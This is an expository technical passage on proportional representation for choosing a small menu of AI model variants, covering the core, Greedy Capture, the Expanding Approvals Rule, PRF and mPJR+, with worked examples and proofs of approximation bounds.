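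### From distance to lost reward

Users care about the reward they get, so distance matters only as a guide to it. For weights over fixed reward functions, the earlier bound on regret used the largest difference in any single weight. Another bound uses the sum of the absolute differences |vᵢ − wᵢ|, written ‖v − w‖₁. Suppose the expected value of each reward is at most R in absolute value under every policy. Changing the weights from v to w then changes any policy's score by at most ‖v − w‖₁ · R, because reward i contributes at most |vᵢ − wᵢ| · R to the change. By the same argument as before, a user with weights v who receives the policy trained for w loses at most 2 · ‖v − w‖₁ · R. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The bound still holds, because a given policy's penalty is the same under v and w and therefore cancels.

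Actual regret can behave very differently from this upper bound. Suppose training can produce only two policies. Policy A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and policy B scores 0 and 1. A is best for anyone who puts more than half their weight on helpfulness. The developer trains a variant for a helpfulness weight of 0.6 and gets A.

| User's weight on helpfulness | ‖v − w‖₁ | Upper bound on regret | Actual regret |
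|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The user who is farther away loses nothing, and the closer one loses 0.1. If the developer instead offers only B, trained for a helpfulness weight of 0.1, users at 0.45 are 0.7 away from B and 0.3 away from A, which was trained for 0.6. If there are enough of them, they have an objection in favour of A with a factor of 2.3, even though A would serve them worse. A factor of α in distance therefore does not imply the same factor in regret, and the closer variant can even serve a user worse.

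A developer with a short list of trained policies can avoid this problem by measuring each policy's expected rewards and calculating every user's regret directly. The audit works with these regrets because it only compares losses for the same user. But regret can violate the triangle inequality. A user with equal weights has zero regret from both A and B, and a user who cares only about helpfulness has zero regret from A. The inequality would then imply that the second user also has zero regret from B, but that regret is 1. Greedy Capture's guarantee therefore does not apply to regret, and some populations may have no choice with a reasonable α.

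### Tiny gains and large losses

Even with accurate distances, the core can seem to give weight to the wrong differences. Suppose ten users lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with five at 0.45, four at 0.55 and one at 1.0. The developer can offer k = 2 variants at any positions.

| Chosen variants | Loss at 0.45 (5 users) | Loss at 0.55 (4 users) | Loss at 1.0 (1 user) | Total loss | Hare core? | Droop core? |
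|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0.5, 1.0} | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | No | No |
| {0.45, 1.0} | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| {0.45, 0.55} | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |

The k-center answer is {0.5, 1.0}, which puts every user within 0.05 of a variant. Under the Hare quota, the five users at 0.45 can object, because a variant at their position would reduce their loss to zero. Choosing {0.45, 1.0} satisfies them, and the four users at 0.55 are one short of the quota needed to object.

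Under the Droop quota, four users are enough. Each group can then insist on a variant at its own position, so {0.45, 0.55} is the only choice in the core, and the last user is 0.45 away from the nearest variant. As in the six-user instance, allowing a larger α doesn't help.

The objection is that comparing ratios gives weight to tiny gains and disregards large losses. Moving from {0.45, 1.0} to {0.45, 0.55} puts four users 0.1 closer to their nearest variant and one user 0.45 farther away. If a difference of 0.1 is too small for anyone to notice, the move is plainly bad and the objection succeeds. If people do notice it, the case is less clear, because the total loss rises only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45, which is the same as for the k-center answer.

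A natural reply is to set a minimum meaningful difference, τ, and to count an objection only if every member of the group would gain more than that:

d(i, y) + τ < Dᵢ(X) for every user i in the group.

With τ = 0.05, {0.5, 1.0} becomes acceptable under both quotas, because none of the nine users near the middle could gain more than 0.05. With τ = 0.1, {0.45, 1.0} is acceptable under the Droop quota too. The rule only removes objections, so any choice already in the core or the α-core still passes, and the known guarantees still hold. It also leaves {0.45, 0.55} acceptable. To help the last user, the developer has to add a second aim, such as minimizing the largest loss. With τ = 0.05, that aim selects {0.5, 1.0}.

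Blind comparisons are probably the best way to set τ. If users can't tell the proposed variant from their current one, or pick it no more often than chance, the gain should not count. The developer can set a separate threshold for each user, which avoids deciding whether one person's 0.1 is worth the same as another's. The threshold should also be at least as large as the error in the estimated positions. If estimating a user's position from a different half of their answers moves it by 0.1, a gain of 0.1 is too small to support an objection. Given the results on PRISM, a threshold that meets these requirements could be so large that no group has an objection to a single shared variant.

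The threshold does less to address the other half of the complaint, which is about large losses. If users notice gains smaller than 0.05, the Droop quota still requires a variant close to each of the two groups, and the last user is more than 0.4 away from both. A developer who finds that distance unacceptable can add a third variant, or use the Hare quota and choose {0.45, 1.0}.

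## What can be guaranteed when only rankings are known?

Preference data usually show which option a user picked, but not how strongly the user preferred it. People also find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, which is an important reason for collecting rankings, according to *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (2024). Suppose that each user ranks the candidates from best to worst and the developer learns nothing else.

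Users and candidates still lie in a preference space, but the developer does not know the distances. A metric is consistent with the rankings if d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) whenever user i ranks x above y. Many metrics are consistent with the same rankings, and the developer cannot tell which one is correct, so a guarantee based on rankings has to hold for all of them.

The developer can use rankings alone to test whether a set of variants is in the exact core, by counting the users who rank each unchosen candidate above every chosen variant. If the candidate list is short, the developer can test every possible set this way, and any set that passes is in the core under every metric consistent with the rankings. Distances become important when no set is in the core or the list is too long to search, because the developer cannot tell from rankings how strong an objection is.

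### The Expanding Approvals Rule

For longer lists, *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection* (Kalayci, Kempe and Kher, 2023) uses a simple version of Aziz and Lee's voting rule, the Expanding Approvals Rule.

1. In round 1, every user approves their first choice. In each later round, every remaining user also approves the next candidate in their ranking.
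2. As soon as n/k remaining users (rounded up) approve the same unchosen candidate, the rule opens it and removes those users.
3. If fewer than k variants are open after the last round, the rule fills the empty places with any candidates.

This rule is close to Greedy Capture but uses positions in a ranking instead of distances. In the 12-user example with k = 3, it opens the variants at 0 and 1 in round 1 because each is the first choice of four users. By round 3, the users at 20, 24, 36 and 40 have all approved the variants at both 24 and 36, and the rule opens one of them, with either choice giving a result in the core.

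The Expanding Approvals Rule can even do better than Greedy Capture. A slightly simplified example from Kalayci and Kempe (2026), *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation*, has users at 0, 4, 8 and 12 on a line, candidates at 3, 6 and 9, and k = 2. Greedy Capture opens 6, because its ball is the first to contain two users, and that ball reaches the other two users before any other candidate can open. Whichever candidate then fills the second place, two users could halve their distances by switching to the remaining candidate. The Expanding Approvals Rule opens 3 and 9, which gives every user their first choice.

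### The guarantee from rankings

Kellerhals and Peters derive a guarantee for the rule from a condition called rank-JR, where JR stands for justified representation. Rank-JR requires that, for any number r, if all members of a group that meets the quota have the same candidate among their top r choices, at least one member has a chosen variant among their top r.

The Expanding Approvals Rule always satisfies this condition. Suppose no member of such a group had a chosen variant in their top r. Users leave only when the rule opens a candidate they have approved, so the whole group would still be present at the end of round r. By then they would all have approved the shared candidate, and the rule would have opened it.

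Kellerhals and Peters then prove that every choice satisfying rank-JR is in the (2+√5)-core (2+√5 ≈ 4.24). Let y be an unchosen candidate and S a group that meets the quota. Let i be the member of S who ranks y lowest, in position r, and let a = d(i, y).

1. Every member has y in their top r, so by rank-JR some member j has a chosen variant x in their top r. Write b for d(j, y).
2. All of i's top r candidates are within a of i. Going from j to y, then to i, then to any of these candidates covers at most b + a + a. So j has at least r candidates within b + 2a, and x must be one of j's r nearest. Therefore d(j, x) ≤ b + 2a.
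3. Switching from x to y improves j's distance by a factor of at most (b + 2a)/b, which is 1 + 2a/b.
4. Going from i to y, then to j, then to x covers at most a + b + (b + 2a). So i improves by a factor of at most 3 + 2b/a.
5. Write z for a/b. At least one of the two users gains by no more than min(1 + 2z, 3 + 2/z). This is largest when the two terms are equal, which gives z² − z − 1 = 0. The positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, and the factor is 2 + √5.

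The proof works for any quota above n/(k+1), so the guarantee also holds for the Droop quota if the developer runs the rule with that quota. Kalayci and colleagues had proved a factor of (5+√41)/2, about 5.71, for the same rule, and Kellerhals and Peters improved the analysis.

### Why no rule can do better

Kalayci and colleagues also prove that no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a factor below 2 + √5. The cyclic preferences from the earlier six-user example show this. With k = 3, one of the example's two areas gets at most one variant. In that area, user a₁ ranks x₂ first, then x₃, then x₁. User a₂ ranks x₃, x₁, x₂, and user a₃ ranks x₁, x₂, x₃.

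Suppose the rule opens x₁ there. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality and are consistent with the rankings:

| User | Distance to x₁ | Distance to x₂ | Distance to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 6.85 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| a₂ | 4.24 | 4.24 | 1 |
| a₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Users a₁ and a₂ could each cut their distance by a factor of 4.24 by switching to x₃. (Tiny changes to the distances remove the ties without noticeably changing this factor.) With the distances in the earlier example, they would cut it only by a factor of 2, but the rankings are identical, so the rule treats both cases the same. If the rule opens x₂ or x₃ instead, relabelling the users and candidates produces an equally bad case.

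The best factor achievable from rankings alone is therefore exactly 2 + √5 (about 4.236). With known distances, the best factor is between 2.1508 and 2.414, so having only rankings makes the worst case between 1.75 and 1.97 times as bad. That increase seems modest, given that rankings are so much easier to collect than distances.

### Total distance

Rankings are a much worse basis for minimising total distance. Metric distortion is the largest possible ratio, over all metrics consistent with the rankings, between the total distance of a rule's choice and that of the best choice. *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (Banihashem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best deterministic rules for choosing a single variant have a distortion of 3.

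Plurality Veto is one such rule. Every user gives a point to their first choice. The users then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those with points left, and the candidate that loses the last point wins. Kellerhals and Peters prove that the winner is also in the (2+√5)-Droop core for k = 1. A developer who deploys one shared policy can therefore get both guarantees from this rule.

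With three or more variants, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee finite distortion when each user's loss is the distance to the nearest variant. Suppose there are four users, and each user's own position is a candidate. Ana and Ben rank each other second, as do Cleo and Dan. With k = 3, the rule has to leave one user without a variant at their position, say Dan. The rankings allow Ana and Ben to be almost at the same point while Cleo and Dan are 1 apart, so the total loss is 1, when leaving out Ana instead would have made it almost 0. The distances can be equally unfavourable if the rule leaves out someone else.

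The largest loss has the same problem, and *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (2025) addresses it by letting the rule query a limited number of distances. In the four-user example, the two distances from Ana to Ben's position and from Cleo to Dan's are enough. The core requires no distances in this example. A quota is two users, and any set of three variants leaves only one user without their first choice, so every such set is in the core.

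Kalayci and colleagues do obtain a bound on total distance for large groups. Suppose a group has at least α times the usual quota, with α above 1. The Expanding Approvals Rule ensures that its members' total distance to their nearest variants is at most

1 + 6.71 · α/(α − 1)

times their total distance to any single candidate. For a group of two quotas this is about 14.4. The 6.71 in the formula is 1 plus the old factor of 5.71, so using 4.24 in the same argument lowers the bound for two quotas to about 11.5. These are still weak guarantees. A group that loses eleven times as much as it needs to has a serious complaint.

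The requirement for a larger group would remain even if the developer knew every distance. Suppose k = 3 and 12 users form four clusters of three, with the clusters all at distance D from one another. A quota is then four users. At least one cluster has no variant, so its three users have a total loss of 3D. These three and one user from a cluster with a variant make up a quota, and placing a variant at the unserved cluster would reduce their total loss from 3D to D. With k + 1 clusters of k users each, the same argument gives a reduction by a factor of k. In the 12-user example, a group of two quotas would need at least five users from other clusters, and moving them all to the new variant would add more loss than it removes.

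Extra variants reduce the worst-case total distance only slightly. One variant can keep the total distance within 3 times that of the best single candidate for every metric consistent with the rankings. Peters (2026) proves in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* that some set of five variants lowers this factor to 2.7384.

### Larger groups instead of larger gains

The (2+√5)-core still depends on the triangle inequality. Requiring a larger group for an objection, instead of a larger gain, avoids this. The question is then how small γ can be if we must always be able to choose k variants so that, for every candidate y, at most γ · n/k users rank y above all k of them.

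The multiplier of 32 mentioned earlier comes from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019), by Jiang, Munagala and Wang, and holds for any preferences in which an extra variant does no harm. They start from a lottery over menus and turn it into a single menu in stages. For rankings, the same approach gave 16, which later work reduced to 9.82. In *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026), Song and Nguyen lower the multiplier to 6.24 for the general case and give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves 11.6. They note that no multiplier below 2 works for every set of rankings.

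*A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) credits a 2024 paper by Nguyen and Song with a figure of 5.03 for rankings. But the 2026 paper gives 9.82 as the best earlier figure for rankings, so 6.24 is safer to rely on.

A simpler version of Song and Nguyen's proof, with a multiplier of 6.67, shows why such constants are not much use for a short menu. The proof first uses about three quarters of the places to satisfy a version of the condition for at least 94% of users. It then repeats this for the remaining users, each time with less than a quarter as many places, until no users remain. With k = 7, the first stage has five places, the second has one and later stages have none.

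Song, Nguyen and Lin have a better bound for short menus. For any s between 0 and 1, there is a menu of k variants such that, for each candidate left out, at most a share s + (1 − s)ᵏ of users prefer that candidate to everything on the menu. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) contains a short proof, which also starts from a lottery, but over single candidates. Each user's cutoff is the first candidate, going down their ranking from the top, at which the total probability reaches s.

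1. A suitable lottery ensures that, for every candidate y, at most a share s of users rank y above their cutoff.
2. Draw k candidates from this lottery. A given user gets nothing at or above their cutoff with probability at most (1 − s)ᵏ. So some draw leaves at most that share of users without such a variant.
3. Every other user has a variant at or above their cutoff. If they still prefer y, they must rank y above the cutoff, and by step 1 at most a share s of users do so.

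The difficult part is showing that the lottery in step 1 exists. If y is drawn from the lottery, the condition holds on average, because y falls above each user's cutoff with probability at most s. Song, Nguyen and Lin use an equilibrium with personal prices for each candidate to make the condition hold for every y.

With five variants, the best s gives a bound of 46.5%, so no majority can prefer a missing candidate to every variant on the menu. With seven variants, the bound is 38%, or about 2.7 Hare quotas. This is far better than a multiplier of 6.24 but still well above the core's threshold of 14.3%.

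### How many extra variants?

A developer who wants to protect groups of the original size can offer more variants instead. The table gives the number of variants for several group sizes. The third column uses a lower bound by Song and colleagues, who show that some rankings require at least 2k − 1 variants. The last column lists the smallest number of variants for which their formula gives a share below 1/k.

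| Smallest group to protect | Variants if a core choice exists (k) | Sometimes necessary | Always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 33.3% | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| 14.3% | 7 | 13 | 30 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 47 |

A developer who planned seven variants could therefore need at least six more, and 23 more would always be enough. If there are only 30 candidates, adding 23 means offering all of them. These numbers are too high to plan around, so it makes more sense to choose seven variants, count how many users prefer each missing candidate, and add a variant only when that count reaches a quota.

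Another option, in theory, is to choose the menu at random. Song and Nguyen's algorithm can produce a lottery over menus in which each menu protects some of the users. Fewer than 3n/k of a menu's protected users can prefer the same missing candidate, and each user has at least about a 63% chance of being protected. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) suggests dividing time into chunks to implement such lotteries for computer caches. This would suit model variants poorly, because people's preferred variant would come and go, and the developer would have to maintain every variant that appears on any menu.

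### Incomplete rankings

All these results assume that each user ranks every candidate, which almost nobody will do. Sorting 30 candidates takes at least 108 pairwise comparisons in the worst case, even if the user never makes a mistake. PRISM users averaged fewer than six conversations. A typical comparison is also between two responses to one prompt, which is only weak evidence of which variant the user prefers.

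If every user lists only their top r candidates and the Expanding Approvals Rule stops after round r, the (2+√5)-core guarantee still holds for any candidate that every member of the objecting group has listed. But if the lists are too short, the rule may not open any candidates. If users name their top three out of 30, the average candidate appears on 10% of lists, below the 14.3% quota for k = 7. Users have to name at least five to guarantee that some candidate reaches the quota.

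Checking an existing menu requires less from each person. Each user picks a favourite from the menu and compares it with one candidate that isn't on it, and the developer assigns different candidates to different users. The earlier audit of seven variants from a list of 50 needed about 19,000 users who could each judge every candidate, but if each user judges only one of the 43 candidates left off the menu, the developer needs about 800,000 users for the same accuracy.

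Developers will probably fill most of the gaps with a reward model's predictions. The rankings then contain the model's errors, so the guarantees apply to the predicted preferences, not the users' real ones. A sensible compromise is to use predictions to find the few candidates off the menu that might attract a quota of users, then ask real users to compare only those candidates with the menu.

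## Should a larger group get several variants?

Suppose 10,000 users are at position 0, 1,000 are at position 1, and k = 11. A quota is then 1,000 users, so the large group makes up ten quotas and the small group one. Each position has at least eleven candidates, which may differ from one another as long as the users there like them equally well. A choice with one variant at 0 and ten at 1 is still in the core, because every user already has a loss of zero and can't gain from a switch. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* uses this example to illustrate its objection to the core.

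The example simplifies an older one about parks. *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a version in which a government builds 11 parks for a city of 10,000 people and ten distant suburbs of 100 people each. Both k-means and k-median put one park in the city and one in each suburb. Li and colleagues call this unfair and say that a proportional choice gives the city ten parks. Whether the core requires ten depends on where people live within the city. If the city consists of ten neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, even a few metres apart, each neighbourhood can demand its own park, so the core requires ten. If all 10,000 people live at a single point, one park there leaves nobody with an objection.

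The intuition that a city needs ten parks probably comes partly from crowding, which distance to the nearest park does not measure. Model variants don't get crowded, because the developer can run as many copies of one variant as it needs.

### When extra variants help

If users open only the variant nearest to them, a second one at the same position doesn't help them, and requiring it can hurt others. Suppose six users are at 0, one is at 10 and one is at 20, with k = 4 and several candidates at each position. The six users make up three quotas. If they get three variants, only one remains for the other two users, and one of them has a loss of 10. A menu with variants at 0, 10 and 20 would give everyone a loss of zero while using only three of the four places.

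The number of variants does matter when a product uses several at once. An app might show each user a slate of answers from different variants, or a developer might let an ensemble of reward models vote on a single answer for everyone. With one reward model at 0 and ten at 1, the smaller group, which has 9% of users, would win every vote on which the two groups disagree. Citizens' panels raise the same problem. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) studies how to draw such panels at random so that everyone has the same chance of selection and no group has too few members for its size.

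Giving each group a number of models proportional to its size does not guarantee that its influence will be proportional too. If ten models are at 0 and one is at 1, the larger group wins every majority vote. The model at 1 affects the outcome only if the system uses another rule, such as averaging scores or picking one model at random for each answer.

### Three conditions

These three conditions give larger groups a claim to more variants. In each, ℓ is a whole number from 1 to k.

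- **Unanimous proportionality.** If at least ℓ quotas of users (with n/k rounded up) share exactly the same position, the developer must choose the ℓ candidates nearest to it.
- **Proportionally representative fairness (PRF).** Take any group of at least ℓ · n/k users and any distance y. If at least ℓ candidates are within y of every member, at least ℓ chosen variants must be within y of at least one member. The condition mPJR, which Kellerhals and Peters derived from voting theory, is equivalent to this.
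- **mPJR+.** Take any group of at least ℓ · n/k users and any unchosen candidate c. Let r be the distance from c to the member farthest from it. At least ℓ chosen variants must be within r of at least one member.

Choosing one variant at 0 and ten at 1 violates all three conditions. The users at 0 make up ten quotas and have at least ten candidates at distance zero, but only one chosen variant is that close to any of them. For mPJR+, any unchosen candidate at 0 gives r = 0, and again only one chosen variant is within that distance. Choosing ten variants at 0 and one at 1 satisfies all three. A group with members at both positions has no valid objection, because every candidate is at distance 1 from some member, and all eleven chosen variants are within distance 1 of every user.

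Unanimous proportionality requires nothing if no two users are at exactly the same point, so it is mainly useful as a minimum test. PRF and mPJR+ also cover users who are close together.

An example by He and colleagues shows how mPJR+ is stronger than PRF. It has six users and k = 3, and every distance is 1 or 2. The chosen variant x₁ is at distance 1 from users 1, 2 and 3, while x₂ is at distance 1 from user 5 and x₃ from user 6. The unchosen candidate z is at distance 1 from users 1 to 4. These four users make up two quotas, but x₁ is the only chosen variant within distance 1 of any of them, so the choice violates mPJR+. It satisfies PRF because the four users have only one nearby candidate in common, and PRF would entitle them to two variants only if they had two such candidates. Replacing x₁ with z satisfies mPJR+ and puts every user at distance 1 from a variant, an improvement that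 PRF doesn't require.

Both conditions count a variant if it is near any one member, so some members of a large group may have nothing nearby. A stricter rule could require one member to have all ℓ variants nearby, but *Proportionally Representative Clustering* shows that this is sometimes impossible. Suppose two users are at 0 and two are at 1, k = 2, and the candidates are at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The two users at each location form a quota and have a candidate at distance 0, so the developer must choose 0 and 1. All four users together have two candidates within 0.5, so the stricter rule would also require one of them to have two chosen variants within 0.5, but each user has only one.

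For groups of a single quota, mPJR+ is weaker than the core. It requires only that one member has a variant within r, while the core requires that one member has a variant at least as close as c. This is why some choice always satisfies mPJR+, even when the core is empty. Any such choice is still in the (1+√2)-core, by the same argument that proves Greedy Capture's guarantee.

### The Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule

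*Proportionally Representative Clustering* also gives an algorithm that satisfies PRF. The algorithm adapts the ordinal Expanding Approvals Rule to known distances and gives each user a budget to spend on variants.

1. Every user starts with a budget of 1, and balls grow around all candidates at the same rate.
2. When the users inside an unopened candidate's ball have at least n/k left between them, the rule opens that candidate and takes exactly n/k from their budgets.
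3. The rule stops after k openings, when the users have spent everything.

In the example with 11,000 users, the users buy all eleven variants at radius 0. The users at 0 have a combined budget of 10,000 and each variant costs 1,000, so they buy ten. The users at 1 buy the other one.

A group whose size is not a whole number of quotas has some budget left over after opening its own variants. Suppose 50 users are at 0 and ten are at 10, with k = 3 and a quota of 20. There are several candidates at each position and one at 5. Opening two variants at 0 uses 40 of the large group's budget of 50. The remaining 10, combined with the small group's 10, is enough for one more variant. At radius 5, the ball around the candidate at 5 contains everyone, so the rule opens it, and the large group's surplus goes toward a compromise. But mPJR+ would also allow the third variant to be at 0 or at 10, so the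 condition alone does not determine who benefits from a surplus.

He and colleagues adapt the proof for PRF to show that the rule also always satisfies mPJR+. Suppose a group of at least ℓ · n/k users is within r of an unchosen candidate c, but fewer than ℓ chosen variants are within r of any member.

1. By the time the balls reach radius r, the members have paid only for variants within r of them. There are at most ℓ − 1 of these, and each cost n/k.
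2. The members started with at least ℓ · n/k, so they still have at least n/k between them.
3. The ball around c contains all of them, so the rule would have opened c. But c is unchosen, which is a contradiction.

This argument doesn't use the triangle inequality, so a developer can run the rule on regrets or raw dissatisfaction scores and still satisfy mPJR+. The (1+√2)-core guarantee, however, requires the triangle inequality.

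Greedy Capture gives large groups fewer variants because it marks every user within the ball around an open variant as assigned. When it opens a variant at 0, all 10,000 users there stop counting toward further variants, although 1,000 would have been enough to open that one. The algorithm opens one variant at each position and leaves nine places empty. If the developer fills those places with candidates at 1, the result is the unbalanced choice described at the start. Running Greedy Capture again on the remaining candidates works in some small cases, but *Proportionally Representative Clustering* notes that this does not satisfy PRF in general.

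The k-means objective reaches zero once each position has one variant, so every placement of the other nine scores the same. When people's positions differ more, the objective can favour the smaller group. In the earlier 12-user example, k-means may choose {0, 24, 36}. The eight users at 0 and 1 make up two quotas, and all of them are within distance 1 of the unchosen candidate at 1. But only one chosen variant, the one at 0, is within distance 1 of any of them.

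The rule takes time proportional to mn · log n + kmn. With 50 candidates, 100,000 users and k = 7, that is on the order of 100 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds. The guarantee holds however the rule divides each payment among the users in the ball, so a developer can choose the division to serve another aim.

*Proportionally Representative Clustering* proves that, even for k = 2, every algorithm that satisfies PRF sometimes lets a user gain by reporting a false position. The exact core has a similar problem for k = 1. A developer should worry about this more if it asks users what they want than if it infers their positions from ordinary use.

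### Checking a panel or ensemble

The polynomial-time test for mPJR+ that He and colleagues describe is too slow for large data sets. Even with the best known methods, the bound on its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of users. For 1,000 users, 50 candidates and k = 7, the bound is thousands of trillions of steps.

They also give a method that is practical when k is small. For each subset Y of the chosen variants, each unchosen candidate c and each radius r, it counts the users who are within r of c but farther than r from every chosen variant outside Y. These users have at most |Y| chosen variants within r of any of them. If they make up at least |Y| + 1 quotas, they have too few variants, so the choice violates mPJR+. If no combination of Y, c and r produces such a group, the choice satisfies mPJR+. The running time is proportional to mn · log n · 2ᵏ. For 100,000 users,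 50 candidates and k = 7, this is about 11 billion steps, which is feasible, but for k = 40 the factor 2ᵏ alone is over a trillion.

For larger k, He and colleagues propose a condition called DC-mPJR+, which covers fewer groups. For each unchosen candidate c and each ℓ, it covers only the smallest ball around c that contains ℓ quotas of users. Checking it takes about as long as running the Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule.

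A choice that passes is close to satisfying mPJR+. Suppose another group of ℓ quotas has all its members within r of c. The smallest ball around c then has radius at most r, and at least ℓ chosen variants are within that radius of someone in the ball. The distances from a group member to c, from c to that person, and from that person to the variant are each at most r, so the group has at least ℓ variants within 3r, whereas mPJR+ would require them within r.

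He and colleagues tested both conditions on random sets of five variants for up to 100 simulated users in four to six clusters. Depending on the setting, 10.3% to 49.4% of the sets satisfied mPJR+, and 10.5% to 54.4% satisfied DC-mPJR+, so the quick check missed few violations. But developers are unlikely to choose variants at random, and sets chosen by k-means might violate the conditions in different ways. A developer with fewer than about ten variants can use the exact test instead.

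### When the q-th nearest variant matters

PRF and mPJR+ count the variants near a group. The q-core of Ebadian and Micha instead changes each user's loss to the distance to the q-th nearest chosen variant, which Kellerhals and Peters write as dᵠ(i, X). A choice X is in the α-q-core if there is no group of at least ℓ · n/k users, with a set Y of at least q and at most ℓ candidates, such that

α · dᵠ(i, Y) < dᵠ(i, X) for every user i in the group.

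With q = 1 this is the α-core. With q = 2, choosing one variant at 0 and ten at 1 fails for every α, because the second-nearest variant is at distance 1 from each user at 0, and 2,000 of those users could propose two candidates at distance 0. If a product shows each user three answers from different variants and the third matters as much as the first, q = 3 is a natural choice.

Kellerhals and Peters prove that any choice satisfying PRF is in the 5-q-core for every q at once. Suppose every member of a group ℓ quotas in size would prefer the set Y.

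1. Each member marks the q nearest candidates in Y. There are at least q · ℓ · n/k marks on at most ℓ candidates, so some candidate c has marks from at least q quotas of users.
2. Among those users, let f be the farthest from c and j any other. Write a for dᵠ(f, Y) and b for dᵠ(j, Y). By the triangle inequality, the q candidates in Y nearest to j are within a + 2b of all these users.
3. By PRF, at least q chosen variants are within a + 2b of one of them. Going through c to reach that person adds at most 2a for f and a + b for j. So f has q chosen variants within 3a + 2b, and j has q within 2a + 3b.
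4. Switching to Y therefore improves f's loss by a factor of at most 3 + 2b/a and j's by at most 3 + 2a/b. These cannot both be above 5.

Ebadian and Micha had obtained a factor of about 5.7 for one value of q at a time, while also giving every person the same chance of selection.

Kalayci and Kempe prove a converse, that any choice in the α-q-core for every q satisfies PRF with the distance y in the conclusion replaced by αy. So counting nearby variants and measuring the distance to the q-th nearest give much the same condition, up to constants. They also report that rankings alone are enough for a factor of 4 + √13 (about 7.6), if users spend budgets on candidates in the order they rank them.

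### Three conditions for one variant per user

For users who need only one variant, the main alternatives to the core are individual fairness and the transferable core. Kellerhals and Peters credit individual fairness to a 2020 paper by Jung, Kannan and Lutz. A choice is β-individually fair if every user j has a variant within distance β · r(j), where r(j) is, as before, the distance from j needed to reach a quota of users. The smallest β achievable for every population is 2.

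A choice X is in the (γ, α)-transferable core of Li and colleagues if there is no group S of at least γ · n/k users, with a candidate y, such that

α · Σ d(i, y) < Σ Dᵢ(X), where both sums run over the users in S.

Li and colleagues assume that members who gain can pay the members who lose. Chatbot users have no practical way to pay each other, so a developer who adopts the condition needs another reason to add up their distances, such as a belief that total loss measures how well a group is doing.

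With γ = α = 1, the transferable core can be empty. For example, if four users are all at distance 1 from one another and k = 2, any choice leaves two users without a variant at their position, and those two could cut their total distance from 2 to 1. Raising α while keeping γ at 1 is a poor remedy, because Li and colleagues show that the necessary α can grow in proportion to √n, even on a line. Requiring larger groups helps much more. Li and colleagues prove that the (2, 5)- and (3, 4)-transferable cores are never empty, and Kellerhals and Peters improve these to (2, 4) and (3, 3).

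The table gives the implications Kellerhals and Peters state for the three conditions. The last row uses only the part of PRF about groups of one quota, and Greedy Capture also satisfies that part.

| If a choice is… | …it is also | Where this holds |
|---|---|---|
| in the α-core | (1+α)-individually fair | every user's position is a candidate |
| β-individually fair | in the (1+β)-core | the candidates are exactly the users' positions |
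| β-individually fair | in the 2β-core | there are other candidates too |
| in the α-core | in the (γ, γ(α+1)/(γ−1))-transferable core | any γ above 1 |
| in the (1, α)-transferable core | in the α-core | always |
| fair to single quotas under PRF | in the (1+√2)-core, 2-individually fair and in the (γ, 2γ/(γ−1))-transferable core | individual fairness needs users' positions as candidates |

The constants linking the core and individual fairness are the best possible. For a fixed list of models, Kalayci and Kempe redefine r(j) as the smallest distance r such that a quota of users is within r of both j and a common candidate. With this definition, an α-core choice is still (1+α)-individually fair, and a β-individually fair choice is still in the 2β-core.

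The last row gives tighter bounds than combining the other rows. Greedy Capture's factor of 1 + √2 in the first row would imply individual fairness only with a factor of 3.41, instead of the last row's 2. For groups of two quotas, the fourth row would then limit the possible reduction in total distance to a factor of 6.83, instead of the last row's 4.

The same part of PRF also improves an earlier guarantee for Greedy Capture. When a developer runs the algorithm on users' positions alone and groups may propose any point in the space, Micha and Shah's argument gives a bound of about 4.83, which Kellerhals and Peters lower to 3. Suppose a quota of users wants a point y, and let f be the member farthest from y, at distance a.

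1. Let i be the member nearest to y. Every member is within d(i, y) + a of i, whose position is a candidate. So some member j has a chosen variant within d(i, y) + a. Writing b for d(j, y), this is at most a + b.
2. Switching to y improves j's distance by a factor of at most (a + b)/b, or 1 + a/b.
3. Going from f to y, then to j, then to the variant covers at most 2a + 2b, so f improves by a factor of at most 2 + 2b/a.
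4. The two limits are equal when a = 2b, and both are then 3. For any other values, one of them is lower.

### Which condition should a developer use?

The single-variant conditions are so closely related that a developer does not have to pick one before choosing an algorithm. Greedy Capture and the Spatial Expanding Approvals Rule give guarantees for all three. A menu that severely fails one condition also severely fails the others. For example, a menu that is not in the 40-core cannot be 20-individually fair.

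They can still conflict on an ordinary menu. A core choice may leave a user twice as far from a variant as exact individual fairness would allow, and few users would consider that difference minor. When γ is 2, the transferable core can miss a much larger problem. Suppose 49 users form seven groups of seven, each group at a single point and all groups at distance 1 from one another, with k = 7 and several candidates at each point. A developer offers two variants to the first group, none to the seventh, and one to each of the others. Any 14 users have a total loss of at most 7, and no candidate can reduce their total below 7, so there is no objection. Yet the seventh group has no variant at its point, even though it fills a quota and has candidates at distance 0.

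The core is probably the best default for a menu. Its audit is simple, works with any candidate list and doesn't require comparing one user's loss with another's. Individual fairness is easier to explain to a particular user, and the transferable core makes sense only if distances are comparable between people.

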